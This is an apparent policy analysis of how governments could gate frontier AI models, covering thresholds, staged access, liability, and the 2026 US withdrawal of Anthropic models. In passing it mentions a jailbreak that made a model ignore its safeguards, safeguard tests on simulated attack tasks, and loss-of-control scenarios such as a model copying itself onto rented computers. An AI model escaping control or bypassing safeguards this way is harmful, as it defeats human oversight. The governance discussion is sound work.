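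*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to the computing power a model uses when it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the two kinds together in a form such as

$$\text{score} = a \log C_{\text{training}} + b \log C_{\text{use}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights. If the weights are equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute gets the same score when it uses ten times as much to answer. This should track performance better, but users decide after release how long to run a model, so a regulator at the gate would have to guess $C_{\text{use}}$.

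Even training compute is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count the computing power developers use to restart failed runs or to generate training material with other models. A company near the threshold would prefer whichever definition kept it below. Developers can also transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one through distillation, which makes the small model's own training compute a poor guide to what it can do.

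Compute thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that once took $10^{26}$ operations would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ after three years. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, which it calls the best model of 2021. Gopher had 280 billion weights, but by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion outperformed it on a common benchmark. Meanwhile, cheaper chips push a growing number of ordinary models over the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt them but also let more of the efficient models through.

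### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. American law often regulates banks this way because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, little that a company does after shipping a drug can make it more dangerous.

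This approach can cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems or a thief stealing a new training method. It can also cover several small models that are dangerous only in combination. Officials don't have to decide when an updated model counts as new, or predict which training run will produce unexpected capabilities.

But a regulator that knows which companies to watch also needs to know when to stop them. Some event has to trigger the approval requirement, such as a release or the start of a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies might have to disclose major decisions that are likely to increase capability substantially. To comply, a company would have to predict the increase, and such predictions fail when a capability is unforeseen.

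A developer might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms involved, any attempt would be obvious. They are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a spending threshold would miss. They admit they don't have a very good answer to this problem.

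### Measured capability

A capability trigger would catch a dangerous small model that the other triggers miss. But it depends on tests whose reliability is in doubt. A mistake at this stage is especially serious, because a model that doesn't set off the trigger gets no further review.

Imagine that one test decides whether a model needs approval and another decides whether it gets it, and that each detects 60% of dangerous models. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the chance that the regulator stops a dangerous model is only

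$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

If every large model went to the second test automatically, the regulator would stop 60% of dangerous large models. A capability trigger can do nearly as well if the regulator sets it low enough to respond to a skill that appears well before the dangerous one. If the trigger sent 95% of dangerous models to the second test, the regulator would stop 57% of all dangerous models, but would also have to review many more harmless ones.

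Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one subjected them to regulation. The government could make testing compulsory, but it would then need some other trigger to decide which companies must test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a relative threshold that would cover general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The threshold moves automatically as models improve. However, a dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones appear, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous even if it scores poorly on general benchmarks.

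### Hard caps on computation

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping computation as well as requiring approval. The computation behind any AI output could not exceed $10^{27}$ operations in total, and no system could run faster than $10^{20}$ operations per second. Security features built into the chips would help to enforce both caps. Below them, developers would need licences based on safety cases, with stricter requirements for more capable systems.

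Aguirre wants to stop the most dangerous systems before anyone builds them, because a company that has spent a fortune on one will be under enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may steal it. A cap is also the only option here that limits unforeseen capabilities without relying on tests, though models below it can still have some. The cap could soon matter much more, since Belfield expected in 2024 that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, 200 times Aguirre's limit, would be possible by 2030.

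It is unclear where the cap should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would prohibit computation above a specific limit, which ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandfold difference. Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms might require a lower cap or make compute largely irrelevant, and that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, perhaps even single chips. A cap would therefore mainly delay the development of more capable systems.

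A government could also combine triggers, using a developer's size to decide who must report and run tests, a training run's compute to decide whether it needs permission, and the test results to decide how strict the release conditions should be. A small company could still develop a dangerous model without setting off any of these triggers.

### Objections to approval

Large companies may end up controlling the regulator. They have most of the expertise and can handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. *Certified Safe* lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of approval regulation, which is a reason to ask who would benefit. Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing safety cases takes judgement and so could allow favouritism, although companies can also lobby officials who are writing fixed rules. *Frontier AI Regulation*, several of whose authors worked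 for AI companies, recommends relying on independent experts and limiting the movement of staff between the regulator and the firms it oversees. A high threshold for requiring approval would spare small developers the paperwork. All of this depends on the government being able to hire people who understand the technology.

In the United States, approval might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court treated software as speech. An appeals court did not extend this treatment to code that only gives instructions to a machine, and the Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval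 system with proper procedural safeguards. Restrictions on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Mark and Scher think slow agency rulemaking is a bigger legal obstacle. Congress would have to pass a law giving an agency the power to approve models, and the agency's procedures might then be too slow to keep up with the technology. This is a serious problem for any trigger that needs frequent updates, and a reason to prefer one that goes out of date slowly, such as company size.

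Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once had weaker drug standards than the United States but moved towards the American ones. That took decades, however, and an unsafe drug mostly harms people in the countries that allow it, whereas people anywhere can misuse a published model. Belfield proposes selling advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI, which would give them a more immediate incentive to do so. The proposal depends on a few countries continuing to control the supply of chips.

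The last objection is that approval gives the state too much power. Officials who can refuse a model could use that power against political opponents, and a system for monitoring chips could be used to monitor people. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would limit what information the state may collect and how it may use it, set up oversight boards, and make the powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. Aguirre argues that monitoring could be confined to large clusters of chips, without access to the data or models on them. This is plausible while dangerous models need large data centres. If such models come to run on ordinary computers, the government could enforce its refusals only by controlling what people may possess and use, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a serious risk to personal liberty.

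## Designs that depend less on prediction

Approval before release relies on tests that may miss a capability and on triggers that may not catch the right models. Several other designs are meant to limit the damage when these tests or triggers fail. Some slow the spread of a new model so that fewer people can exploit an unexpected capability. Others make it more likely that someone notices harm early and can stop it.

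### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment, or "if-then commitment", ties a precaution to a test result. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until better safeguards are in place. The developer or a regulator writes down the condition and the response in advance, and testers check whether each new model meets the condition. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when a model will meet the condition.

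A developer's commitment to respond if tests find a dangerous capability works well even when forecasts are wrong. If the capability arrives three years early, the testers find it and the developer responds as promised. But the commitment depends on detection. A dangerous model that passes the test doesn't trigger the response, and the conditions won't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

The response can also take time to prepare. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, that is an increase of

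$$2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

times. If a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour tasks, and better security takes a year to build, work has to begin when models can manage tasks of about 7 hours. A sudden jump like Mythos Preview's would leave even less time.

Companies can also weaken their voluntary promises. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments, now makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify. This condition is understandable, since a pause by one company may achieve little, but it makes the promise much less useful to a regulator. A law could bind every developer, though officials would still need to check the test results.

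### Staged access and Project Glasswing

Staged access limits the damage when a model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed, because few people can misuse it and the developer knows who they are. The best-known trial of this design is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. The partners and these organisations were to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

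It did so on 22 May. Anthropic's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

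The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes the three levels of access that Anthropic adopted in October. The company tested the arrangement with 50 simulated attack tasks on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for users approved to simulate attacks. For this last group, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

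The safety of this arrangement therefore depends heavily on checking who the users are. A criminal who took over a security tester's account could use the model's full hacking ability. Vetting is also a weak protection if the model turns out to have an unexpected ability in another field, because an organisation that is careful with software flaws may have no experience with dangerous biology. Still, limiting access to a few hundred organisations reduces the number of people who might discover such an ability and misuse it.

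Staged access can leave out people who need the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, warns that open-source developers and the people who secure industrial equipment may lack access or money. People outside the programme also depend on warnings from those inside it. According to Quartz (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

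### Whether Glasswing bought useful time

A head start helps defenders only if they can fix their software before attackers get a comparable model. In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models did about as well on its hacking tasks as the best closed models released four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a range of four to seven months. If that range holds, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, counting from April.

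AISI cautioned that its figures did not show how soon open-weight models would match a jump as large as this one. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made a comparable jump in April, so Anthropic alone could not control how long the head start lasted.

By May, patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

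The totals looked worse in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws, with only 217 marked as fixed. In two months, the record had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Maintainers of the file-transfer program curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

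The count from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, leaves out some fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws, including some whose reports they had never answered. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the findings to maintainers by then, so maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. That is much higher than 217 out of 37,966, but still low.

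Neither count includes what the partners fixed in their own products, which is probably most of the benefit. Anthropic says that Glasswing verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but it has not said how many the partners fixed. Companies can usually patch their own code faster than volunteers can patch open-source projects. Customers of another Anthropic tool, for example, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used a model that was already public, which suggests that defenders could have done some of the work without Mythos Preview.

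VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the programme had succeeded in its purpose of fixing flaws before attackers used them.

Glasswing probably gave useful time to large companies with staff to write patches, but much less to projects run by a few volunteers. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that some software may never get fixed, however long the private access lasts. A regulator who wants staged access to help everyone would need to pay for repairs as well as limit who can use the model.

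### Incident reporting, monitoring and recall

Some unexpected effects of a technology appear only after its release. An incident reporting system collects accounts of harm and near misses from developers and users, so that an agency can look for patterns and warn others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a system because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

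Its general approach is "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests, and outside evaluators would check it. The law would protect those evaluators, as well as employees who report dangers. Bommasani and colleagues take no position on particular bills, and they want any threshold for these duties to be easy to revise or replace. Their proposals would help a regulator learn what a company knows, but a company can't disclose a capability it hasn't noticed.

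One incident report can lead to others. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic found its incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. By late August, AISI had also announced a serious failure to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). A system that relied on victims to report would have missed Anthropic's incidents, because the victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

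A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it, filter requests, ban customers, and test the model again when somebody publishes a better technique. These measures are the main protection against changes in a model's abilities after release. Suppose criminals use a model's new ability to do $2 million of damage a day, and the developer takes 20 days to notice and another 10 to stop them. The damage totals $60 million, but noticing in 10 days would reduce it to $40 million.

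Sometimes responding to a problem takes longer than noticing it. OpenAI's staff could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in by stopping the test when they received the June security alert. Monitoring therefore needs somebody on duty with the authority to shut a model down.

A company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 when the American government forced it to, but it can't recall published weights. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can publish the weights again.

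Monitoring fails for the same reason. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that filters and user limits don't reliably carry over to open models, because they depend on controlling access. Governments have to protect the targets instead, by patching software or checking orders for dangerous genetic material.

### Liability and insurance

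Liability does not require the regulator to predict anything, but when a capability was unforeseen, who pays can depend on which rule courts apply. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and it may avoid liability by showing that nobody could have expected the danger. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

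That incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose an accident would cost $500 billion, the developer has assets of $50 billion, and a precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth

$$0.005 \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$2.5\text{ billion}$$

to society. The developer can lose only what it has, so to the developer it is worth

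$$0.005 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$250\text{ million}$$

If the precaution costs $1 billion, the developer has no financial reason to take it.

Compulsory insurance can close part of this gap. With $100 billion of cover and premiums that accurately reflected the risk, the precaution would save the developer up to $750 million. But insurers can't easily price unprecedented accidents, because they have no past claims to work from. Insurers also prefer independent losses, and one flaw in a popular model might lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. The United States makes nuclear operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps what they owe.

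The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. The developer would then pay for some of the risk of a disaster whose damages it could never afford. This works only if smaller accidents happen before the disaster. Liability is therefore useful against ordinary harms from unexpected abilities, but weak against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

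### Radical optionality

A government can also prepare to regulate without imposing many restrictions yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how it would do so, and that competent institutions take years to build. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They think the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing may be worth its cost.

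Under their proposals, developers would first report test results and security measures to the government, and auditors would later check the developers' claims. The reporting burden could be small. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would have had to send an email every few months.

Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. They note that releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported such a plan might have had little protection. They also propose that the government hire more experts, expand its own testing and set security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, since it can no longer control the weights once a foreign power has them.

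These measures should help officials hear about a surprise sooner and understand it better, but they don't stop a release. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish companies or political opponents. A well-prepared government might therefore see a danger coming and have no legal means of preventing it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may at some point no longer be enough.

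A more common objection is that officials who have the means to regulate will use them too readily. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise these officials, and that gathering information and hiring experts are hard to abuse. Their answer is convincing for the measures they list, but less so for the stronger powers a government would need to stop a release.

### Planning for many futures

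Radical optionality leaves open which abilities a government should build first. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose, adapted from military and emergency planning. Planners imagine many different crises and ask which abilities the government would need in each, without estimating how likely each crisis is.

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. Planning for a wider range of outbreaks might have revealed this gap.

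The method has three steps. Planners first collect scenarios in four areas: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In each area they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anybody intends the harm, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations to cover. They then rate how useful each government capability would be in each scenario. Finally, they apply a rule for choosing among the capabilities. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability $c$ would help without serious side effects:

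$$\text{score}(c) = \text{number of scenarios with } A = 1,\; E \geq 2,\; X \leq 2$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the capability applies to the scenario, and $E$ and $X$ are ratings of its effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But when the researchers counted only actions that would decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so a government that lacked only one of the 12 might fail.

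These results are very preliminary, since no capability had more than two ratings and the researchers did the rating themselves. The most practical recommendation is to decide now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to contact the companies that own them and have the legal power to make those companies shut the model down.

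A plan like this can work for an unforeseen capability if the resulting crisis resembles one of the scenarios, but it may fail otherwise. The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but it does not measure whether the government can already do it or show when to act.

### Broad principles and specific rules

Any of these designs can be written as a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or as a specific rule that requires a particular test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to do only what the rules require. Principles adapt better, but they leave companies less certain about what is required and cost more to enforce.

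The difference matters most when nobody predicted a capability. A developer that ran every required test has obeyed the rule, even if it then discovers a danger that no test covered. The principle would still require it to deal with that danger.

Definitions raise the same problem. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the $100 million threshold much faster than a legislature.

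Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules. If regulators can't judge those practices either, a principle may let a developer decide for itself what is safe. A few firm rules, for instance on reporting incidents and securing model weights, would then be safer than principles alone.

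### Whether preparation comes too late

Supporters of approval before release can object that preparation is useless against a harm that is fast and irreversible. Suppose again that a model has a 5% chance of causing a loss of $500 billion. If officials can act only after its developer has published the weights, their expertise does nothing to prevent that loss. If they could find the danger beforehand in 60% of cases and block publication, they would save on average

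$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$15\text{ billion}$$

before counting the cost of delay. Preparation is valuable here only if officials have both the time and the power to use it.

Winter and Bullock reply that restricting AI in democracies might not prevent a catastrophe, because research would continue in authoritarian states. They add that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. These are good arguments against a long general ban, but much weaker against a short delay before a developer publishes weights. Winter and Bullock also argue that governments cannot build institutions in a hurry, which is a reason to establish in advance the power to delay a release.

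For a hosted model whose harms build up gradually, monitoring and a prepared government may be enough. Publishing a model's weights calls for at least a light check beforehand. A law could require developers to give notice before publishing and let officials object within a fixed period, as American law did for new drugs in 1938. That would not prevent theft of a model or protect against a danger that officials also missed, so the government would still need the other designs.

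| Design | Forecast failure | Detection failure | Post-release change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | Strong, if the response is ready in time | Weak, because the tests never set off the response | Weak, unless the developer keeps testing |
| Staged access | Strong, because defenders can prepare before wider release | Partial, because fewer people can misuse the capability | Partial, until the developer widens access or loses the weights |
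| Incident reporting and transparency | Partial, because officials learn what the developer has found | Partial, but often only after some harm | Partial, if somebody notices and reports it |
| Monitoring and recall | Partial, because testing usually finds the capability first | Strong for hosted models, if harm is slow; weak for published weights | Strong for hosted models, if harm is slow; weak for published weights |
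| Liability and insurance | Partial, because the developer has a reason to respond | Partial, up to what the developer and its insurer can pay | Partial, but courts may blame the user instead |
| Radical optionality | Strong, if officials also have the power to act | Partial, because better testers may still miss it | Partial, if the government can still control the model |
| Capability-based planning | Partial, because agencies know their roles but not when to act | Partial, if the crisis resembles a scenario | Partial, if the crisis resembles a scenario |
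| Broad principles | Strong, if regulators oversee developers closely | Weak until somebody notices the danger | Partial, because the developer's duty continues |
| Specific rules | Strong only for dangers on the list | Weak, because the developer can comply and still miss the danger | Weak, unless the rules require new tests |

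## How governments gate AI models as of late 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government held back three leading AI models, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. The European Union has a law on powerful models, but developers can release one there without waiting for approval. California relies mainly on publication and reporting, as New York will from January 2027. Britain tests models only when their developers agree.

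### The American order of 2 June

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that included a plan for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Interest in testing revived after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

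It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

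This is a capability trigger, and it measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone engineer a biological virus but was poor at hacking. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could therefore stay out of the framework without breaking the law. One that joined would have no right under the order to appeal the NSA's decision.

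### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

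The evidence was a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting Fable 5 to ignore its safeguards. According to press reports, it came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and Amazon's chief executive took the matter to the White House. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the letter was a last resort. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

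Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, carried the same risk, and that the jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. The department has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this was the first time anyone had used export controls to restrict access to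 an AI model.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal basis plausible but uneven. Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees rather than ordinary users, and some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards. The law may also cover a model's answers if they help someone build hacking tools. Using a model over the internet is much less clearly an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law covered it.

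Anthropic had few ways to appeal. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still bring narrower claims, for example that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those take time.

Both models were available again by 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The government had not published any condition for lifting the restriction, so outsiders had no standard for judging whether the models were ready to return.

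### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 without needing a letter. It had shown the government its plans and what the model could do, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. It did so on 26 June and told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

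The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, requests like this are voluntary in name only. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear, since a company may also prefer a short delay to being blamed for a cyberattack.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the June order called for, but did not publish it. On 4 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain about what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk.

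| Step | Evidence | Who decided | Legal power | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | The president | General presidential authority, with no new power over developers | None, but developers need not take part |
| Directive of 12 June | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | Probably export control law | Narrow claims in court |
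| Return of both models by 1 July | No published test | The Commerce Department and Anthropic | Probably the same law | None needed |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 from 26 June | OpenAI's briefing, with no published finding of danger | OpenAI, at the government's request | None stated | None, though OpenAI could in theory refuse |
| Framework of August | Classified hacking tests, under the June order | The NSA's director sets the threshold | The June order | None under the order |

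### Whether the withdrawal was a sound precaution

The Commerce Department sent its letter after Fable 5's release, so the letter was a recall. The recall worked because the model ran on Anthropic's servers and the company had not published the weights.

On Sacks's account, the decision is fairly easy to defend. The government had evidence of a specific danger, first asked for a less drastic remedy, and chose a measure it could reverse in a few weeks. If only the safeguards kept a very large number of users from building working attacks, waiting for a full study could have been reckless.

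If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, removing Fable 5 is hard to defend, because attackers still had an adequate substitute. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. That is hard to explain if the ability itself was a grave danger, but it could make sense if the danger came from one company's unusually weak safeguards. Nobody outside the dispute can tell which explanation is right, because the government published neither the jailbreak test nor a threshold for failing it.

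The measure also prevented useful work. According to Just Security, some allied governments were relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems and lost access along with everyone else. A smaller restriction, such as limiting Fable 5 to vetted users until Anthropic repaired the safeguards, might have protected people nearly as well. Sacks describes an offer to let Anthropic fix the problem, but he does not explain why the eventual order had to cover Mythos 5 and every foreign user.

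The episode also gave developers a reason not to look for flaws in their safeguards, since a successful attack by a partner they invited may lead to a worldwide withdrawal. Published rules could reduce this problem by giving developers time to fix flaws and promising more lenient treatment to those that report them promptly.

### Critics who want a law and critics who don't

Some of the strongest critics think the government should be able to stop a model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to letting a president decide without a public standard. For instance, a president could secretly treat one political party as a trusted partner and give it a new model before an election, or delay a company's model while a favoured competitor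 released its own.

Its concern about favouritism has some basis in the government's treatment of Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were still fighting in court when the letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. These events make the government's undisclosed evidence harder to trust, though they don't show that the jailbreak was harmless.

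The think tank wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal two days before the letter. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and the government to be able to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism.

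Opponents of licensing disliked the episode for a different reason. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls, but called the directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI" and objected to the centralisation of control over advanced computing. A statute would not fully answer the objection to centralisation, because it would make central control permanent, even if more predictable. Supporters of a statute can reply that the June letter showed the government already has much of this control and can use it without rules.

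### Three bills before Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
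| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what showing | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The model has not received approval | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| How fast | An emergency order can take effect on a preliminary finding | Approval must come before release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

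The entries on emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act are based on the July version of the bill, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

The July version has the most detailed emergency procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor could see their records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

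The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order based on a preliminary finding would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

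This puts the burden of proof on the government, contrary to the strong form of precaution. The threshold is also high. The government must show a foreseeable catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For weapons, including cyberweapons, it must also show that the model provides help that is "not otherwise publicly available".

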